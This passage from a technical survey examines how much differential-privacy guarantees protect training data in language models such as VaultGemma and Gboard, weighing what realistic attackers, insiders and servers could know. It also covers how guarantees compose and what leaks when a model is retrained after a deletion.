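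Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, cover attacks on many people at once. For pure differential privacy (δ = 0) under substitution, an attacker whose chance of success against one person was p beforehand has at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

afterwards. This is Bayes' rule with the odds multiplied by e^ε. If ε = 1 and p = 1% for each of 1,000 people, the limit is 2.7% each, so the attacker can expect to succeed against at most 27 people instead of ten. The targets' data have to be independent, but the attacker may know, or even choose, any number of other records.

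Swanberg and colleagues then calculated the ε needed to protect different secrets in text used to fine-tune a language model. They measured the attacker's advantage as the share of the remaining uncertainty that the model removes, (p′ − p)/(1 − p), where p′ is the chance of guessing the secret after seeing the model. They limited this advantage to 5%. The table's chances of guessing a name or password follow from their ε values and the formula above.

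| Secret | Chance of guessing the most likely value without the model | ε that limits the advantage to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in an email, given the surrounding text | About 1 in 180 | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | About 1 in 5 | 0.25 |

An audit that plants random numbers could therefore detect no leakage at ε = 10 while a common password or an easily guessed name remained exposed. Swanberg and colleagues caution against using their bounds to justify weaker protection in general.

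In their 2024 work on record-level inference, described earlier, Cherubin and colleagues make a similar calculation directly from the settings of DP-SGD, without a numerical accountant. Kulynych and colleagues note that the calculation relies on an approximation. Swanberg and colleagues list it as covering only attackers who consider all candidates equally likely.

### Why a large ε may still stop ordinary attacks

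At ε = 7, pure differential privacy allows a membership attack to be right 99.9% of the time, yet known attacks often fail against models with such guarantees. Lowy and colleagues try to explain this by considering an attacker who knows less about the other records. The attacker knows a pool of 2n records and that the developer picked n of them at random, but not which ones. Their definition, practical membership privacy, compares the outputs when the target record was picked with the outputs when it wasn't, averaged over all possible choices of the other records. Any algorithm that satisfies pure differential privacy with a given ε also satisfies this definition with the same ε or a smaller one.

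They first study the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random, with lower-loss options more likely to be picked. In one simulation, it picked a point close to six numbers drawn from a pool of twelve.

| What the guarantee has to cover | ε | Greatest accuracy of a membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversary, any dataset | About 28.5 | Almost 100% |
| Strong adversary, datasets from this pool | 5 | 99.3% |
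| Attacker who doesn't know which records were picked | About 2.14 | 89% |

Most of the drop in ε comes from the dataset being easier to protect than the worst possible one. The rest comes from the attacker not knowing the other records. An attack that is right 89% of the time would still be serious.

An attacker's ignorance of the other records protects a record more when the data contain outliers. When Lowy and colleagues multiplied two of the twelve records by 100, a mechanism with ε = 10 had a practical ε of 0.123, which limits attack accuracy to 53%. An attacker who knows every other record can allow for any extreme ones. Without that knowledge, the attacker can't tell whether an extreme record is present, and this uncertainty hides smaller effects.

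For Gaussian noise added to an average of 100 records, ε fell from 10 on the pool to less than 0.9. That result used δ = 0.01, which is 1/n and far above the usual recommendation. It also reveals little about how well the other records hide the target. The calculation pairs each dataset containing the target with one in which another record from the pool replaces it, and the remaining 99 records cancel. The same bound would hold for an attacker who knew those 99, so it leaves out the effect in the example with 256 records, and actual leakage to an outsider could be lower still.

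None of these simulations used DP-SGD, and the exact calculation was feasible only for tiny datasets because its running time grows exponentially with n. Lowy and colleagues expect the attacker's uncertainty to matter more in larger datasets. Their results make it plausible that the attacker's ignorance helps defeat practical attacks on trained models, but don't show how much of the gap it explains.

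### Which guarantees compose?

Privacy guarantees that do not rely on added noise can fail after two releases. Officials might publish an exact vote count on election night and another after one late ballot arrives. Each total hides individual votes well, but the difference between them reveals the late voter's choice. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that practical membership privacy lacks the composition property of differential privacy, because later releases can reduce the attacker's uncertainty.

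PAC privacy has a similar problem if users can choose their queries after seeing earlier answers. Suppose the answers have narrowed the 128 possible subsets to two, equally likely. The attacker now submits a query that returns 1 for one of those two subsets and 0 for all 127 others. Under the original probabilities, the output has a variance of 0.0078. Given the earlier answers, the variance is 0.25, so noise based on the original probabilities would have a variance 32 times too small.

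Xiao and Devadas proved that, for a fixed series of releases, the limits on each release's leakage add up to a limit on the total if the developer sets the noise with one of their procedures. For releases that depend on earlier ones, they gave a method that simulates the whole series together. The method of Zhu and colleagues tracks the attacker's changing probabilities, so the limits add up even when a hostile user picks each query. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the same result to database queries. However, *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) finds that simple addition overstates the total leakage and that the resulting excess noise builds up over many releases.

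Kaissis and colleagues write that no relaxation based on limited background knowledge composes adaptively. The theorem for PAC privacy is consistent with this because it covers releases by a single developer who keeps track of them all. If another organisation publishes something about the same secret subset, the developer's probabilities are wrong and the total no longer holds. Kaissis and colleagues' own guarantee composes only when the data and mechanisms are fixed in advance. They count standard DP-SGD as such a case, although each of its gradients depends on earlier noisy updates.

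| Guarantee | What the attacker must not know | Does it compose? | What remains if the attacker finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless or partial-knowledge privacy | Enough of the other records | Not in general | Only the protection from any added noise |
| PAC privacy | Which random subset was used | Yes, if one developer tracks every release | No general guarantee |
| Practical membership privacy | Which records in a known pool were used | No | The mechanism's ordinary ε |
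| Kaissis and colleagues' relaxed guarantee | The target's content | Only for mechanisms fixed in advance | The mechanism's ordinary trade-off curve |
| Bounds for harder goals | More about the target than the baseline assumes | Yes, by composing the ordinary guarantees first | The same trade-off curve, with a higher baseline |

### Should the attacker's ignorance decide ε?

The case for accepting a large ε is that the strong adversary is rare and the noise needed to stop it reduces accuracy. A hospital that never releases its patient records can reasonably expect an outsider to know few of them. If it chooses ε as though the outsider knew all but one, it may get a less accurate diagnostic model and little extra protection against the attackers it is likely to face.

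The main objection to assuming a less informed attacker is that attackers can learn more later. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about an attacker's knowledge "very brittle", because future releases of information can invalidate them. If new data leak, a developer can't withdraw copies of a published model or add noise to them. Such assumptions are also hard to state precisely. For example, an attacker who is assumed to know only the general characteristics of the population has almost no information about the dataset.

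A sensible test is whether the ordinary guarantee would still be tolerable after such a leak. For the image classifier with ε = 8 discussed earlier, the full trade-off curve limits even the strong adversary to an advantage of about 0.57. Some developers could accept that if their assumptions fail. With Gaussian noise at ε = 28.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 0.97. A developer who chose that ε because outsiders currently know little would have almost no protection left if those outsiders learned the other records.

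The reasons for expecting less leakage than ε allows also differ in how long they last. Protection from unknown background records shrinks as those records leak, while uncertainty about the target protects that person until someone learns more about them, even if every other record becomes public. A dataset without extreme records remains easier to protect whatever the attacker learns, and the absence of such records explained most of the drop in ε in Lowy and colleagues' first simulation. But the developer has to examine the private data to establish that it is easy to protect, and publishing the result could reveal something about the records.

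## Could anyone attacking a deployed system know this much?

Ertan and van Dijk write that privacy analyses traditionally give the attacker additional knowledge "that is not realistically available". Hardly anyone outside the developer will ever have all of it, but developers publish some of it, and people can learn other parts depending on their role. A customer sees the model's answers, a phone that takes part in training receives a model, and whoever runs the training may see nearly everything.

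### Who holds which ingredient

Google has published the weights of VaultGemma, the language model described earlier, for anyone to download. It also uses federated learning on users' phones to train word-suggestion models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and has published two quite different designs for this, one in 2023 and one in 2026. The table adds two generic cases, a model that customers can only query and a model that a hospital fine-tunes on a small private dataset. Each row describes the position of one possible attacker.

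| Attacker | Target's content | Other records | Batch membership and sizes | Partial gradient sums | Intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer querying a model through an interface | Partly: only if they already have a candidate record | Partly: whatever is public | Unavailable: stays with the developer | Unavailable: needs the batches and every model | Unavailable: at most, successive product versions |
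| Anyone with VaultGemma's weights | Partly: may have the document, but not the sequence containing it | Partly: some sources are public, the exact mixture is not | Partly: expected size published, membership not | Unavailable: needs the batches and every model | Unavailable: Google released the finished model |
| Phone taking part in Gboard training, 2023 | Partly: friends know some of what the target typed | Unavailable: text stays on the other phones | Partly: minimum round size published, membership not | Unavailable: other phones' updates go to the server | Partly: one model for each round it joins |
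| Gboard's server, 2023 | Partly: receives an update computed from the text | Partly: receives updates, not text | Available: the server runs the rounds | Available, unless secure aggregation hides single updates | Available: the server produces them |
| Operator of Gboard's 2026 system | Unavailable: uploads are encrypted | Unavailable: uploads are encrypted | Available: sees which uploads each round uses | Unavailable: computed inside trusted hardware | Partly: those the program releases |
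| Nurse with the hospital's fine-tuned weights | Partly: may have treated the patient | Partly: all the public records and some private ones | Unavailable: stays with the developer | Unavailable: needs the batches and every model | Partly: the public starting model |

"Unavailable" means only that the system doesn't supply the item. A leak could change any of these cells.

### Attackers who have only a finished model

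The customer in the first row can run the simple loss test if they have a candidate record, but in the 2021 audit described earlier, that test gave a lower bound that was only a small fraction of the stated ε. With a full copy of the other records, the customer could also train comparison models with and without the target. They still couldn't subtract the other records' contributions from the training updates, because they wouldn't have those updates.

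Someone with VaultGemma's weights can inspect every parameter, but still knows little of what the strong adversary is assumed to know. *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence, with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989. To calculate the partial sums, an attacker would need all 100,000 updates, which would fill about 400 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. The attacker would also need the 13-trillion-token corpus, cut into the same sequences, and a list of each batch's contents. They would then have to compute about 52 billion gradients, as many as in the original training run.

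An attacker may not have even the target record in full, because the training software packs several documents into one sequence or splits a document across several. An attacker who has somebody's web page may have only part of the sequence that contains it, and so can't calculate that sequence's gradient exactly.

The unknown records would probably hide the target very well. Suppose each one's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example with 256 records. In a batch of 517,989, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 72, over a hundred times that of the added noise. The stated guarantee includes none of this protection, and the estimate could be badly wrong if the contributions vary together.

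The guarantee does depend on the secrecy of the batches. A sequence joins about four batches on average during training. If an attacker had every noisy update and partial sum but not the batch lists, the greatest advantage would be about 2%, by the large-M formula for Poisson sampling. If the attacker also knew which four batches had used the sequence, μ would be √4/0.614, or 3.3, and the greatest advantage would be about 90%.

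Google's batching method is at least close to the one in its proof. The software draws Poisson batches, then pads or truncates them to a fixed size, with padding making up less than 2% of a batch. Someone who saw only the shape of the data passing through the chips would therefore learn little about how many real sequences a batch contains.

The choice of privacy unit leaves a gap that an attacker can benefit from without any unusual knowledge. The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the general conversion for groups gives ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

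Google also ran an attack that requires no knowledge of the other records. It sampled about a million training texts, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. Earlier Gemma models reproduced detectable amounts of training text, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even when the test allowed the continuation to differ by up to 10%. The developer ran this experiment on the weights it released, and testing for copying is much cruder than membership inference.

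### Phones that receive successive models

Federated learning exposes intermediate models, unlike VaultGemma's release, because each participating phone has to receive the current model before it can compute an update. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained this way and put into Gboard. Each round used at least 6,500 phones, and the noise multiplier was 7.

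A phone joins training only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, so the server can't draw phones uniformly at random. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, whose privacy proof doesn't rely on secret batches. The algorithm correlates the noise in different rounds so that the running total of the updates stays accurate. Its guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before it takes part again, a gap enforced by a timer on each phone.

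The guarantee covers every intermediate model, including those sent to phones, and protects everything one device contributes. Xu and colleagues report it in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a measure whose parameter ρ equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise. The production models had ρ between 0.25 and 1.86, or ε between 4.49 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At the ends of this range, the corresponding Gaussian curves limit the strong adversary's advantage to 0.28 and 0.67. These figures exclude any leakage from tuning the settings or choosing which version to release.

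Xu and colleagues estimate that about 4.2 million phones were available to train the Spanish-language model for Spain. If each was equally likely to be in a round of 6,500, an attacker with 1,000 phones would have at least one in 79% of rounds, and could collect the models from those rounds. A few consecutive models are enough to work out a noisy update. A well-funded attacker could therefore get intermediate models, but not the updates from the thousands of other phones in each round.

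The server is in a much stronger position. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a service provider trusted to implement the method correctly. The noise is added after the server sums the phones' updates, so it protects people from those who see the resulting models, but not from the server.

In experiments on Gboard's next-word model, Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed from individual updates, and could often put them back into sentences. Neither processing the text in small batches on the phone nor adding noise there prevented this. The attack did not need any other user's data.

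One reason that such attacks can work is visible in the mathematics of next-word prediction. Many models have an adjustable offset for each word in the vocabulary, and training moves it according to

(number of times the word occurred) − (sum of the probabilities the model gave it).

For a word the user never typed, the first term is zero, so the offset goes down. If "biopsy" occurred twice and its predicted probabilities added up to 0.01, its offset goes up by an amount proportional to 1.99. Anyone with the model from before and after this training can identify many of the words without subtracting other people's contributions.

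Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, addresses this problem by giving the server only the sum of many phones' updates. Google used it for two of the models, American English and Spanish in Spain. It made training notably slower and was difficult to combine with the large rounds needed for strong privacy. For the other models, Google's own controls limited the server's access to individual updates, including code that used the updates briefly and did not store noiseless intermediate totals.

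### Trusted hardware in 2026

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected trusted execution environments to play a larger role. These are protected areas of a server that hide their memory from the server's operator and can prove which software they are running. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has since moved Gboard training into these environments.

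1. The training program goes into an access policy, which Google publishes in a public log.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and ties the upload to that policy.
3. A key service, itself running in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to the software named in the policy.
4. That software trains the model and adds the noise.
5. The operator receives only the results that the program releases.

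Outsiders can now read the program and check how it adds noise, which they could not do with the old server. An engineer who wanted individual updates couldn't get them just by changing the code, because the keys work only with programs named in the policy.

The operator still has some of the strong adversary's knowledge, because it can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what is in them. Daly and colleagues therefore claim no benefit from secret sampling. To gain that benefit, they suggest either shuffling the uploads verifiably or having the program request more uploads than it needs so that the operator can't tell which ones it used. Either change would reduce the provable leakage without adding more noise.

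The new system has already reduced the leakage by scheduling phones better. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, one phone could contribute up to eight times in the old system, with at least 561 rounds between contributions. With 11.8 million uploads collected in advance, the maximum fell to three and the minimum gap rose to 1,822 rounds. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 performed about as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model with ρ = 0.641. The lower ρ reduces the strong adversary's greatest advantage from 0.43 to 0.26 and its greatest true positive rate at 1% false positives from about 12% to 5%.

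Restarting a training program after a crash can leak data in a way that is easy to miss. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can safely resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but resuming from an earlier state would make it release the round 200 model again with different noise. An operator who could collect 100 such versions could average them and reduce the noise to a tenth of its original level.

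The protection depends on trusted hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations. They also acknowledge that an observer may learn from side channels such as the timing of a computation. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, but the key service enforces this only on a "best-effort basis". A failure could also expose more than before, because phones now upload their encrypted training data instead of gradients. The reported models have at most 10 million parameters, so the results are not yet evidence about training at VaultGemma's scale.

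### A small private dataset

When a hospital fine-tunes a public model on 1,000 patients' notes, each note has few others to hide it, and a single nurse may know hundreds of them. Mixing in public text hides the notes less than you might expect from the batch size. Suppose each batch contains 50 private notes and 950 public texts, σ = 1, and the contributions vary as in the VaultGemma example. An outsider who sees one update but knows none of the other records has an advantage of at most 0.12. If the outsider knows which public texts were in the batch and can calculate their gradients, the maximum rises to 0.32, close to the strong adversary's 0.38.

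That attack requires an update made during training. If the hospital publishes only the final weights, an attacker can subtract the public starting model's weights from them, but the difference combines the effects of all the fine-tuning steps and doesn't isolate one step or one patient. The hospital can delete the checkpoints and batch lists after training so that no one can obtain them later.

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that the starting model may have memorised personal information during its own training, which private fine-tuning does not erase. The risk is greater if the weights are public, because attackers can probe them freely. Google pretrained its 2023 Gboard models on public web text, so their privacy guarantees cover only the data from users' phones.

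### How an attacker could get closer

An insider can most easily learn what the attack requires. Someone who can read the training data doesn't need a membership attack, but many employees can read logs without having access to the data. If the logs list the records in each batch, they contain the information that raised the attacker's advantage from 2% to 90% in the VaultGemma calculation. That calculation assumes the attacker also has the updates and the partial sums.

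Insiders may also see quantities that the proof doesn't cover. VaultGemma's software built each update from 64 partial gradients and added a portion of the noise to each. If the portions were equal, the noise in one partial gradient had an eighth of the full standard deviation, or 0.077C. Someone who could read that partial gradient from the chips and subtract the other sequences' gradients would detect a target with a full-length gradient almost without error. This is a calculation from the published design, not a reported breach. A compromised trainer could also leave out the noise, or store evidence about the records in the final weights by using a loss like Annamalai's.

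In federated learning, a dishonest server could fill a round with participants it controls. If it controlled 6,499 of the 6,500 phones in a round, secure aggregation would still reveal only the total, but the server could subtract the contributions it knows to recover the remaining one. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

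Having the phones add the noise doesn't solve the problem. Daly and colleagues say that Google's older system could combine secure aggregation with noise from the phones. If 6,500 phones add equal shares of noise that add up to σ = 7, a server that controls all but one of them can subtract its own phones' noise along with their updates. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 7/√6,500, or 0.087, times C. If trusted hardware adds all the noise before the operator sees anything, an operator who runs the fake participants still knows the sum of their updates but can't remove any of the noise. The operator is then the strong adversary that the guarantee was proved against.

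This route is much harder for an outsider. An outsider who controlled 1% of the eligible phones would have about 65 in a round of 6,500 and wouldn't know the other updates, of which there would be more than 6,400. The arithmetic shows what a server could do if nothing checked that its participants were real, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

An attacker can achieve part of the same effect by poisoning the training data, because they know the records they plant and can choose them to make the target easier to detect. In the experimental 2021 dataset attack described earlier, the attacker chose all the other records, but no outsider could do that to a web corpus. Under the same assumptions as before, planting half of a VaultGemma batch would reduce the variation from the unknown sequences only from 72 to 51.

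As Kulynych and colleagues argue, the guarantee already covers poisoned data. Xu and colleagues similarly claim that a phone running Gboard may lose its own protection if it breaks the participation rules, but doesn't weaken the protection of phones that follow them.

### Comparing models before and after a deletion

When someone asks a company to remove their data, the company may retrain its model without it. An outsider with access to both versions can then learn most of what the strong adversary learns from knowing the other records, much as the two vote counts described earlier revealed the late voter's choice.

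The same idea works approximately for models trained to a minimum of a smooth loss without added noise. Let θ₁ be the parameters with the target and θ₂ the parameters without it. The other records' gradients add up to zero at θ₂, so their sum at θ₁ is approximately H(θ₁ − θ₂), where the matrix H describes how quickly that sum changes with the parameters. The target's gradient at θ₁ has to cancel this sum, so it is approximately H(θ₂ − θ₁). An attacker might estimate H from data about similar people, without knowing the actual records. The method works less well on large neural networks, because two training runs can end at different parameters even on identical data.

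With noise, the comparison can still help an outsider, but they cannot do better than the strong adversary. Suppose a company publishes a noisy sum over the whole dataset, with C = σ = 1, and later publishes another without the target. Subtracting one from the other removes the other records but combines the noise from both sums. The outsider's advantage is then at most 0.28, compared with the strong adversary's 0.38. If the company publishes nine such sums after the deletion, the outsider can average them before subtracting and raise the advantage to 0.36. However many sums follow, the advantage never exceeds 0.38, because only the first sum used the target's data.

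This requires fresh noise each time. If the developer reran training with the same random seed, the first update of each run would contain the same noise, and subtracting one update from the other would reveal the target's clipped gradient exactly. Anyone who sees the deletion request also learns that the person was in the data, whatever the noise, so only the content of the record is left to protect. These figures are calculations for simple releases and don't establish how much a deletion from a deployed neural network would reveal.

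### What guidance asks developers to state

NIST, the US standards agency, finished its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. In its announcement, NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, and says the guidance should help organisations think more consistently about such claims.

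The draft that NIST published in December 2023 arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The threat model is near the bottom, along with access control and data collection, and every part depends on those beneath it. The draft defines the threat model as a description of who can be trusted and who should be considered malicious. It also warns that a breach of the raw data would nullify the guarantee.

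The draft uses "threat model" to mean whom one has to trust, while most proofs use it to mean what the attacker knows. A Gboard user needs to know both, because the proof covers a strong adversary who knows every other phone's data, but in 2023 it did not cover the server, which knew less about the other users but could see updates without any noise.

OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page in the project's registry of deployments, makes the same distinction between trusted and adversarial curators, where a curator is whoever collects the data. People who add noise on their own devices don't have to trust the curator, but the results are less accurate. According to NIST's blog, a trusted curator can add the least noise, but distrust of the curator is often the reason for wanting differential privacy.

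The published disclosures vary in how well they answer these questions. Xu and colleagues name the trusted party, the outputs covered, the unit, the neighbour relation and the limits on participation, and say that tuning is excluded. *VaultGemma* gives the unit, neighbour relation, sampling method and accounting method, but has no comparable statement about who is trusted. Daly and colleagues say what the operator can see, including the batch membership that many systems would treat as an internal detail. To fill in a row of the table at the start of this discussion, a reader most needs to know what the operator can see, and ε doesn't provide that information.

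In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned adding noise to statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Desfontaines criticised the decision in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The order doesn't concern model training.
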